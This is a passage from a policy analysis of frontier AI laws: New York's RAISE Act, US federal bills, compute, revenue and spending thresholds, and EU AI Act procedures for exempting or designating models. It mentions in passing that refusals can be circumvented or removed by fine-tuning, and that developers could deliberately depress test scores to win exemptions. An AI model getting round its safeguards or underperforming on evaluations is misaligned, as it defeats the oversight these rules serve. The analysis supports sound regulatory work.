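New York began with a different design. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. The Act defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, or one that its developer had distilled from such a model. Its duties applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total.

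A cost test is harder to maintain than a compute figure because computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost test already set the effective limit. If the price halved, that limit would double to about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP without any decision by the legislature.

Hochul had signed the Act on condition that legislators amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in group revenue. It also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications towards the compute total. Because it drops the cost test, it covers some models just above 10^26 operations that the original did not, and it adds a requirement that smaller developers publish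 release reports. But a laboratory with no sales that has spent $300 million on frontier computing, previously a "large developer", now falls into the lower tier.

Dropping the distillation clause caused the clearest loss of coverage. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, uses it only internally, and sells a smaller model distilled from it with 10^25 FLOP. The original Act treated both as frontier models. Under the amended Act, the company still has duties for the larger model, including, if its revenue is high enough, regular summaries of the risks of using that model internally. But it doesn't have to publish a release report for the smaller model, which is the one the public will use.

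A company that distils a rival's model now has no duties under the Act unless it has also trained a frontier model of its own. The original clause would also have missed some of these companies, because a company had to have spent $100 million in total to be covered. It was also too broad, since it covered distilled models however weak they were. A designation power could have covered only the capable ones, but neither version of the Act contains such a power in Cooley's description.

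New York gives its regulator more authority than California does. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements. These powers concern what covered developers must do, and an agency cannot ordinarily use them to rewrite a statute's definitions. The Act's exemptions are also fixed. They apply to accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research and to Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, regardless of what their models can do.

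Illinois has since enacted a third state law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The bills in Congress

The first of the 2026 federal texts made revenue a condition of any coverage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft dated 2 June, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue in the preceding year. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue is a large frontier developer. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state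 laws apply a revenue test only to the upper tier. A laboratory with no sales would therefore have to file basic reports in California but would have no obligations under the federal draft.

The draft's definitions consist of these numbers, and it has no clause for designating or exempting a model. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body for testing AI, evaluate models and develop standards, but the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes those standards as voluntary. A CAISI finding that a model below the compute figure was dangerous would not change the developer's duties.

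Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents as a set of requirements that rise with the developer's size. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever their revenue. Two higher tiers depend on totals for the preceding 36 months, including affiliates:

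| Tier | Gross revenue | | AI development spending | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | | No test | Release reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | and | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, annual independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | and | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

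*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier would contain roughly five companies. Its author had complained that under the June draft a rich laboratory without revenue could train frontier models and have no obligations, and welcomed the July bill as a correction. The bill corrects this only in part, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. Such a laboratory would now have to file release and incident reports, but it could spend $20 billion and still need no safety framework or audit until its sales passed $50 million.

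The July bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the figures at least every two years and set them so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Such algorithms are the main reason to lower a compute figure, but the bill does not allow that even if 10^26 turns out to miss powerful models.

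The Under Secretary could not add or exempt an individual model either. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The Secretary would be judging a particular model's danger, but could suspend only models already above the compute threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could not be suspended, even if testing had shown it to be more dangerous than any covered model.

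Congress had three more bills to consider by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced without Obernolte, with two new proposals. All three would place a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the revised version would not override stronger state laws. It remains the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

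Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs on 19 November, outlines the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the Commerce Secretary to stop a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

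Both proposals would let officials act on a model's capabilities, but the power to block a covered model is different from the power to decide which models are covered. Hashim and colleagues compare the blocking powers but do not set out the tests for coverage. Those tests will matter more in a licensing law than in California's, because a model wrongly left out would reach the public without the examination that licensing is meant to provide.

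### Joining the tests with "and" or "or"

California's upper tier joins its two tests with "and". For a developer d, let C(d) be the compute used for its largest model and R(d) the group's revenue in the preceding year. Then

Large(d) = [C(d) > 10^26] and [R(d) > $500 million]

Replacing "and" with "or" would apply the strict duties to any developer that met either test. Consider four hypothetical developers, each of which has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The large firm has $40 billion in annual revenue and has spent $60 billion on AI in three years. The well-funded laboratory has no sales and has spent $4 billion of its investors' money. The state laboratory has no sales and has spent $4 billion of public money. The small firm earns $10 million a year, but its parent group earns $30 billion and has spent $8 billion on AI.

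| Developer | "And" (California's upper tier) | "Or" | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | Strict duties | Strict duties | Large | Very large |
| Well-funded laboratory, no sales | Basic duties | Strict duties | Not covered | Lowest tier |
| State laboratory | Basic duties at most | Strict duties | Not covered | Lowest tier at most |
| Small firm owned by a large one | Strict duties | Strict duties | Large | Large |

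When the test requires both compute and revenue, the small firm owes strict duties only because the laws count affiliates' revenue. Without that rule, a large company could leave the upper tier by moving its frontier training into a subsidiary with few sales. It is also unclear whether the American texts cover the state laboratory. The FRONTIER Act applies to entities operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which may not describe a military laboratory, and both that act and SB 53 exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

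A test that requires both high compute and high revenue misses the two laboratories without sales, and these cases matter. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research may earn nothing from it, yet the model could still escape control or be stolen. Investors or a government can fund such a laboratory for years.

"Or" covers all four but goes too far elsewhere. A supermarket group with $20 billion in sales would owe frontier duties for a small model that forecasts demand for milk. A drafter can avoid this by requiring a lower amount of compute for the revenue part of the test:

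Strict(d) = [C(d) > 10^26] or [C(d) > 10^25 and R(d) > $500 million]

This rule covers every developer in the table and excludes the supermarket. It also covers a large company whose best model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train but exempts a start-up with the same model and few sales, which partly satisfies both McCandlish and Sacks. It still does not cover a rich laboratory that has trained a model of that size but has no sales. The law could close that gap by accepting either high revenue or high AI spending, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires both.

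The rule disadvantages small developers above 10^26 operations, which lose the lighter treatment that California gives them. Such developers are probably rare while training runs of that size remain expensive, but they will become more common as prices fall. None of these combinations covers a small, independent firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply, because its compute, revenue and spending are all low. Only a designation based on capability can cover such a firm.

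### Regulating developers instead of models

If revenue and spending identify the companies that matter, a law could drop the model test altogether. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed basing the trigger for frontier regulation on a characteristic of the developer, such as its total spending on AI research and development, rather than on the compute used for any one model.

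They argue that many of the risks arise from how a company operates. A developer can secure its weights poorly, or give an untested model wide access to its own systems, whether or not a training run crossed a compute threshold. They also argue that training compute is becoming a weaker guide to capability. A company cannot escape a spending test by shifting effort from pre-training to later refinement or to longer reasoning in use, because it has to pay for all of them. The test also exempts small firms. Financial regulators already take a similar approach, supervising large banks as institutions rather than loan by loan.

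An entity trigger would also solve the problem of distilled models if its duties applied to everything the company built. The duties in the American statutes are narrower. SB 53 requires a large developer to have a company-wide framework, but the framework need cover only models above 10^26 operations. A drafter could keep California's test for identifying developers and extend the duties to each covered developer's most capable models, whatever their compute. That would bring in the smaller Claude models without placing duties on any company not already covered.

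Bommasani and colleagues considered general tests based on the developer's size mostly undesirable given the state of the industry. A company's size can be a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small team may build on a published model, or find a much cheaper training method, and produce something the law was meant to cover. A large company may spend billions on AI for advertising or self-driving cars without training a frontier model. A spending test therefore has to define relevant AI work, and that definition is as open to dispute as the counting of operations.

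A law that requires notice or approval before training also needs a compute figure, because officials cannot tell from a company's total spending that a particular training run is about to begin. Total spending suits continuing duties such as security and internal reporting, because officials can use it to identify companies worth watching months or years ahead.

### Revenue as a treaty criterion

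Revenue becomes a less reliable measure when a treaty has to apply it across many countries, because it depends on company law, accounting rules and currencies, and each state controls some of these for its own developers. States that distrust one another can at least agree on what a compute figure means, since an operation is the same in every country.

The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns a developer directly. An American court would probably not read the definition so literally, but the parties to a treaty may have no common court, and a state could rely on the literal meaning to protect its own company. The treaty would need to cover both direct and indirect control, and to specify whether control requires a majority of shares or can also come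 from a large investor's contractual rights.

State ownership complicates a revenue test. If a government counts as the parent of every firm it owns, a ten-person state start-up becomes an affiliate of the national oil company and meets any revenue threshold. If governments never count, a state can finance a frontier laboratory through a ministry and the laboratory can report no revenue. Treating public funding as revenue would help, but some public support is not money. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", so processors that a ministry lends free of charge would not count as the laboratory's spending. If a ministry lent 20,000 processors for three years, their use would be worth about $1.3 billion at a rental price of $2.50 an hour each but about $0.8 billion at $1.50, so the price chosen would decide whether the laboratory met a $1 billion threshold.

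Exchange rates can also move a developer across the revenue threshold even if its business hasn't changed. A Japanese company's revenue of ¥77 billion equals $550 million at 140 yen to the dollar but $481 million at 160. Averaging the rate over several years or setting the threshold in a basket of currencies would reduce these swings. Neither would adjust for engineers costing less in some countries than in others.

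Accounting rules create a similar problem. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company that keeps 30 per cent. The developer exceeds a $500 million revenue threshold if it reports the full amount, but not if it reports only the $420 million it receives. The FRONTIER Act avoids one such dispute by counting AI spending whether a company treats it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. A treaty would need comparable rules for revenue. It would also need inspectors with access to the accounts of companies and government laboratories, which may be secret.

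These difficulties matter most for an "and" test, because a state could exempt its laboratory from the strict rules by understating the laboratory's revenue. A treaty could instead use compute and capability to determine which models it covers, and use revenue only where errors do less harm, such as in dividing inspection costs or giving small developers more time to report.

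## Exempting a model above the compute figure

Unlike the California and New York laws, the AI Act has a procedure for exempting a single model that turns out to be weak. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model should not carry the strict duties, and the European Commission decides. The Act covers the provider's arguments in one sentence and their rejection in another. Most of the detail comes from paragraphs 33 to 42 of the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The guidelines cover this subject much more fully than the consultation draft did, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

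### From filing to decision

Under Article 52(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider may present its arguments for an exemption "with its notification" that the model has crossed or will cross the compute figure. It must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, providers should send these documents through the secure platform EU SEND to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

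Notice is usually due around the start of training, so many providers would have to argue for exempting a model they have not yet trained. The European Commission's guidelines therefore accept forecasts. The filing should describe the model's actual or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include the model's architecture and size, how they selected and processed the training data, their training techniques, and the tools they expect the model to use.

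The provider bears the burden of proof, because the compute count already creates a presumption that the model is advanced. The Commission decides whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call that presumption into question, a test also used in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large technology platforms. If they do not, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them, so a close case goes against the provider.

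Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft of the decision letter. The provider can respond and can see the file on its case, subject to the protection of business secrets. The final decision must give reasons, whether the Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. A provider needs those reasons to challenge a rejection in court. If the Commission published them, other developers could learn what evidence the Commission accepts.

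Filing for an exemption does not suspend the strict duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition for classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and an exemption starts only when the provider learns of it, so the model stays under the strict rules however long the decision takes. A developer that expects to sell a model for a year, and waits four months after release for an answer, avoids at most eight months of duties. By the time the answer arrives, the developer has already done its first full risk assessment, which is probably a large part of the cost.

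The provider of an exempt model must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the exemption change substantially, if it becomes known that they will, or if the exemption turns out to rest on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission may then revoke the exemption. It may also designate an exempt model separately.

### Weak models and harmless ones

A provider can make two arguments. The first is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, which a model must have to present systemic risk under the Act. Disputes over this argument are mainly about test results.

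Alternatively, the provider can concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The guidelines allow for such cases but give no example. One might be a model that matches the leading models in languages, law and general reasoning but is too weak in biology, chemistry and programming to help with an attack.

Such a model would be unusual, because abilities tend to rise together. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites research in which three underlying factors explained 97 per cent of the variation in language models' capabilities. The model might also do other kinds of harm, such as deceiving people on a large scale. In practice, most providers with a realistic case will argue that their model is weak.

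### Why safeguards do not count

A provider with a very capable model might prefer to argue that it has made the model safe, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering its answers. The Commission does not accept this as a ground for exemption. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing, although the safeguards can count towards meeting those duties.

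The main reason to agree with the Commission is that the duties help keep the safeguards working. An exempt provider would no longer have to test its filters against new attacks, report serious incidents or protect the model's weights to the standard the Act requires. Safeguards can also fail in ways that a lack of ability does not, because users find ways around refusals, and anyone who obtains the weights can often remove the refusals with a little further training. When a provider files before training, the Commission cannot test the safeguards because they exist only as plans.

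A developer could answer that the test in Article 52(2) is whether the model presents systemic risks, not whether it would without its safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice might read the Act that way. The developer could also object that a careful firm and a careless one fall into the same class if their models are equally capable. This objection is weaker, since the careful firm has less left to do to meet the obligations of that class.

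The Commission's position is hardest to apply when a developer builds a safeguard into training. Removing virology papers from the training data, for example, is a safety measure, but it can also limit what the finished model is able to do in virology. The guidelines invite providers to describe how they selected their data, as evidence of the model's capabilities, but exclude safety measures as a ground for exemption. They do not settle which rule applies in this case.

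A drafter could decide whether a safeguard counts toward an exemption by asking how easily someone could restore the dangerous ability. If switching off a filter or fine-tuning the model for a few hours would restore it, the safeguard should not count. If restoring it takes about as much work as teaching the model the subject from scratch, the model lacks the ability. A law could also grant exemptions that last only while the provider maintains named safeguards, but officials would then have to check those safeguards, and the result would be close to the strict rules.

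### A standard that moves

High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, so the standard for them rises whenever those models improve. The guidelines do not state how far behind a model must be to qualify for exemption. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to measure the gap. They combine a model's results on four benchmarks, which test general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA-diamond), difficult mathematics (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval). A statistical method called principal component analysis sets the weights so that the total captures as much as possible of the variation between models:

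S = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

M, G, L and H are the fractions of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, so a perfect model would score 4.90. The regulator picks a reference model on the border of the most advanced group and uses its score as the threshold. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold was 0.99.

A model with results of 78, 60, 75 and 90 per cent on the four tests scores

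S = 2.03 + 1.96 + 1.73 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 2.25

The model is well above the threshold if GPT-4o is the reference, but the same model falls well below it if the regulator later chooses a reference model that scores 3.84.

Exempting a model because others have overtaken it suits a regulator that wants to concentrate on a few leading models, but the exempted model is no less dangerous than before. A model that could help an amateur attack a water system in 2025 can still do so in 2027. One argument for exempting it anyway is that by then the amateur could use a better model and defenders would have had time to prepare. This argument fails if the newer models have strong safeguards and the older one is no longer required to have any, because the amateur will choose the older one. A drafter could prevent this by refusing exemption to any model that can perform certain listed dangerous tasks, however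 far behind the leaders it is.

The Act also makes it difficult for a provider to benefit from the moving standard after its first filing. Article 52(2) lets a provider argue for an exemption only with its notification. Article 52(5) lets a provider request reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated the model under Article 52(4). A provider whose model entered the class through the compute presumption has no equivalent procedure, even if the model has since fallen far behind newer ones. This difference seems hard to justify, since the Commission has individually examined a designated model but may never have examined a presumed one.

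Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, which would let outdated models drop out of the high-impact group without individual requests.

### A worked example

Model K, an invented example, has 120 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (120 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12), or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, K uses about one seventy-seventh as much. The Commission's reference model scores 3.84 on the formula above. This example uses the 2025 benchmarks only to show the arithmetic, because Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought that HumanEval might no longer distinguish between the leading models.

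K's developer must file before training, so it forecasts the score from three smaller models built in the same way. They used 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and scored −1.2, −0.1 and 1.0, a gain of 1.1 for each tenfold increase in compute. K will use 13 times as much compute as the largest of them, and log10(13) is about 1.11, so the forecast is

S = 1.0 + 1.1 × 1.11 ≈ 2.2

The developer files this forecast along with the smaller models' results, K's design, a description of the data and the planned training schedule. The developer's case is stronger because an error of a whole point would not close the 1.6-point gap, and because K exceeds the compute figure by only 30 per cent. The Commission would also want to know whether the smaller models used the same methods, and whether K might do better at long tasks with tools than at exam questions.

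The application would probably fail if the forecast covered only pre-training but the developer planned to train K afterwards to reason at length. In the table, that later training adds 10 per cent to the compute and raises K's results to 86, 85, 97 and 96 per cent.

| Stage | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | K's score | Reference score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification, before training | 1.3 (planned) | 2.2 (forecast) | 3.84 | Good case for exemption |
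| First tests of the trained model | 1.3 | 2.25 | 3.84 | Exemption stands |
| After reasoning training | 1.4 | 3.90 | 3.84 | Developer must notify again, and the Commission may end the exemption |
| A year later, after the leaders improve | 1.4 | 3.90 | 4.40 | K trails again, but Article 52 sets out no procedure for a new request |

The compute count barely changes between the second and third rows, so the Commission could not detect the improvement from compute alone. It might learn of the improvement from the developer's advertising. A developer that tells customers K rivals the best models will struggle to defend a filing in which it claims K is far behind them.

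### How exemptions go wrong

A forecast can be too low even when the developer is honest. Hobbhahn and colleagues call predicting capabilities from scaling laws "still elusive", and a developer seeking an exemption has a reason to choose the lowest forecast it can defend. Under the guidelines, the provider must notify again after a "substantial change", but it decides for itself whether a better result than expected counts as one. A firmer rule would end every forecast-based exemption when training finishes, unless the provider files measured results that support the exemption.

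Measured results can also be too low. A developer might train the model to do badly on the chosen tests, or run them without the tools and instructions that bring out its full ability. A hurried team can also leave these out by accident. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and prescribe how to run each test. If the regulator got much better results using the methods the provider said it had used, the regulator's results would count instead of the provider's. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect developers to avoid low scores for fear of looking weak to customers. That deterrent is much weaker for a confidential filing, because the developer can show the Commission one set of results and customers another.

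Later upgrades are a particular problem. Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run, including after release, counts as part of the same model's life. An exemption granted to a weak first version could therefore still cover a much stronger version two years later, unless the provider notified the Commission of the change. A drafter could limit the exemption to the version that officials examined and require a short new filing for each major release.

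Requests could also overwhelm the office. If 60 models a year crossed the figure, providers sought exemptions for half of them, and each request occupied two officials for six weeks, the office would need 360 person-weeks, or about eight full-time staff. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Since the duties continue while a request is pending, a backlog mostly hurts developers, but it endangers the public if officials start approving requests without checking them.

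Cheap tests could first identify models that need no further testing. In an illustrative scheme from Hobbhahn and colleagues, a model is cleared if it scores either below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro or below both 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH-level-5. The remaining models take more expensive tests of programming and machine-learning work. Simple first tests are also the easiest to fail deliberately, so officials would need to rerun them themselves on a sample of models.

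### The public record

Searches in December 2026 found no public record of a provider requesting an exemption or the Commission granting one. Either may have happened without a public record, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish exemption decisions. Article 52(6) does require it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but an exempt model would be absent from that list, as would a model whose provider had never notified the Commission.

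Providers may have had little reason to apply for an exemption. Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice for these models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, so they already have safety procedures they can extend to one more model at modest cost. Applying also requires them to hand over a lot of technical information. Bertuzzi reported in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information with the AI Office, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

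An exemption has become more valuable since the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Open-source developers have another reason to apply for an exemption, because the Act excuses them from some documentation duties only if their model is outside the systemic-risk class. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide for users of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, suggests that the exemption may suit very large models built mainly as research artefacts. A model that its developer builds and uses solely for scientific research needs no exemption, because the Act does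 not apply to it.

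## Designating a model below the compute figure

Developers have no reason to ask for designation, so under the AI Act the European Commission itself has to find capable models below the compute figure, with help from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must then show what a model can do, or how widely people use it, with evidence strong enough to defend in court.

### The two routes to designation

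Article 51(1)(b) of the Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if the Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Article 52(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission make that decision on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel. The Commission must base the decision on criteria in Annex XIII.

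Article 52(1) provides another route, for a model that presents systemic risks and that nobody has notified to the Commission. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines limit this route to providers who broke a duty to notify. At present a provider has that duty only if its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP or is a large modification of a model already in the class. This route therefore deals with models that turn out to be above the figure, for example because the Commission counts the operations by another method.

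| | Designation under Annex XIII | Designation for failure to notify |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must show | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models | The model met the condition for notification and the provider did not notify |
| When the strict duties begin | When the provider learns of the decision | When the model met the condition, which may be months earlier |
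| Fine for not notifying | No, because the provider had no duty to notify | Possible |
| Reassessment under Article 52(5) | Provider may ask after six months | Not available |

The later start under Annex XIII is fair to a provider that stayed below the figure and had no notice that the strict duties would apply. But under the Act's wording, that provider's position is less certain than the table suggests. Article 51(1)(a) covers every model with high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the compute figure is only one way to establish them. Read literally, the article already covers a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the leading models, even without a designation decision. Under the guidelines, its provider does not have to submit a notification, but the strict duties still apply as soon as the model has the capabilities. A drafter can avoid this uncertainty by specifying that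 the strict duties apply to a model below the figure only if it is designated.

Designation under Annex XIII comes with no grace period. A provider above the compute figure knows before training that the duties will apply, but a designated provider may have been selling its model for a year when it suddenly has to produce a full risk assessment. The general right under EU law to be heard before an adverse decision should give it some warning. A law could also allow, for example, 60 days for the assessment while requiring incident reports from the first day.

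A provider whose model is designated under Annex XIII must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reassess it. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The procedure suits a model that newer ones have overtaken. Because the reasons must be new, a provider who thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has to go to the EU courts instead, normally within two months of the decision.

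### The Annex XIII criteria

Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the seven criteria. Five concern the model's capability and two concern how widely people use it.

| Criterion | What the Commission considers | Evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Capability, indirectly |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | Capability, indirectly |
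| (c) | Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | Capability, indirectly |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | Capability, indirectly |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the range of tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability, directly |
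| (f) | High impact on the EU market through reach, with a presumption at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Reach |

The Commission must take all seven criteria into account, but the annex assigns them no weights and sets no minimum score. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". This flexibility lets officials assess unfamiliar kinds of model but makes their decisions hard for developers to predict. The Commission can specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

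For a model below the compute figure, criterion (c) will usually count against designation. Parameters and data together determine compute, so they add little independent evidence. A persuasive case has to rest mainly on criterion (e), because only test results and observed behaviour can show that a developer has trained an unusually capable model with a modest amount of compute.

Article 51 covers only general-purpose models. Although criterion (d) mentions biological sequences, the Commission could designate a specialised model for designing proteins only if it were also general-purpose. It could not designate a narrow biological model, even a dangerous one.

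### Whether reach is enough

A model doesn't have to be advanced to affect society if many people use it. Chat assistants influence what information their users see, and a slight political slant in each answer can add up over millions of conversations. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) give this example in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, along with gender stereotypes, misinformation and a bias towards American culture. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and propose that providers above certain thresholds report their monthly users. They expect these harms to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities, because reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think the harms are almost certainly happening already.

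It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Article 51(1)(b) refers to "capabilities or an impact", and Recital 111 treats impact through reach as a sufficient reason. However, Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission relies on that definition when it considers exemptions. If the definition controls, a widely used model without high-impact capabilities cannot be designated, and the word "impact" in Article 51 adds almost nothing.

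The presumption in criterion (f) concerns only whether the model has a high impact on the market, so it does not settle this. Its threshold is also low, because it counts business users to whom the provider has "made available" the model. A cloud company that lists a model in a catalogue open to 10,000 European customers might meet the threshold even if few of them ever run it.

In a law meant to prevent catastrophes, a model's reach is more useful for setting priorities than for deciding which models to cover. If officials have five suspect models and time to test two, they have good reason to start with the two that the most people can use. But a model that can help design a weapon needs attention even if only a dozen people have access to it.

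### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European figure. The strict duties did not apply to any model until August 2025, so the Commission could not have used Annex XIII at the time. The case still shows how the criteria work.

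The size of the model and its training data favour designation, the compute does not, and its text-only input and output are unremarkable. Reach is hard to assess because DeepSeek published the weights, so a business could run the model without registering with anyone. The result therefore depends on criterion (e). The experts who proposed the four-benchmark capability score tried it on 33 models in early 2025, with these results among others:

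| Model | Capability score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 3.1 | Probably below 10^25 FLOP |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 2.8 | Not published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | Not published |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 1.0 | Not published |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | 0.5 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

V3 scored far higher than Llama 3.1 405B, although Meta had used more than eleven times as much compute. The European presumption would cover Llama but not V3, the stronger model. V3 would have easily qualified for designation if the Commission had chosen GPT-4o as the least capable of the "most advanced" models, but it would have fallen well short if the Commission had chosen o1-preview. A designation in January 2025 would have been defensible, but the Commission would have had to justify its choice of reference model, and DeepSeek could have pointed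 out that the best models were already well ahead.

Less than a month after releasing V3, DeepSeek weakened that argument by releasing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base. If later training made up about 20 per cent of R1's total compute, as Erben and colleagues estimated, the total was roughly 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the compute figure. Because the Commission counts a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, a designation of V3 would probably have extended to R1, and a decision not to designate V3 would have been out of date within weeks.

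Designating V3 would have achieved less than designating a model that its developer keeps on its own servers. DeepSeek could have assessed the risks and reported incidents, but it could not have secured weights that anyone could already download. Designating an open-weight model is most useful before release, but outsiders then have little evidence of what the model can do. A law could require developers to submit test results before publishing the weights of any model above a lower compute figure, such as 10^24 FLOP.

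An equally clear example from 2026 is harder to find because few developers publish the parameter and token counts needed to calculate compute. The closest examples are the Claude models that, according to Sam McCandlish, advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. That would put them below California's threshold, as V3 was below Europe's. They may all exceed 10^25 FLOP, in which case the European presumption already covers them.

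### What capability evidence can support

#### Benchmark scores

A combined benchmark score suits the Act's test because both compare a model with the leaders. It is also cheap to produce and other people can repeat it. The margin still has to be large. On the four-benchmark score, an error of five percentage points on every test changes the total by

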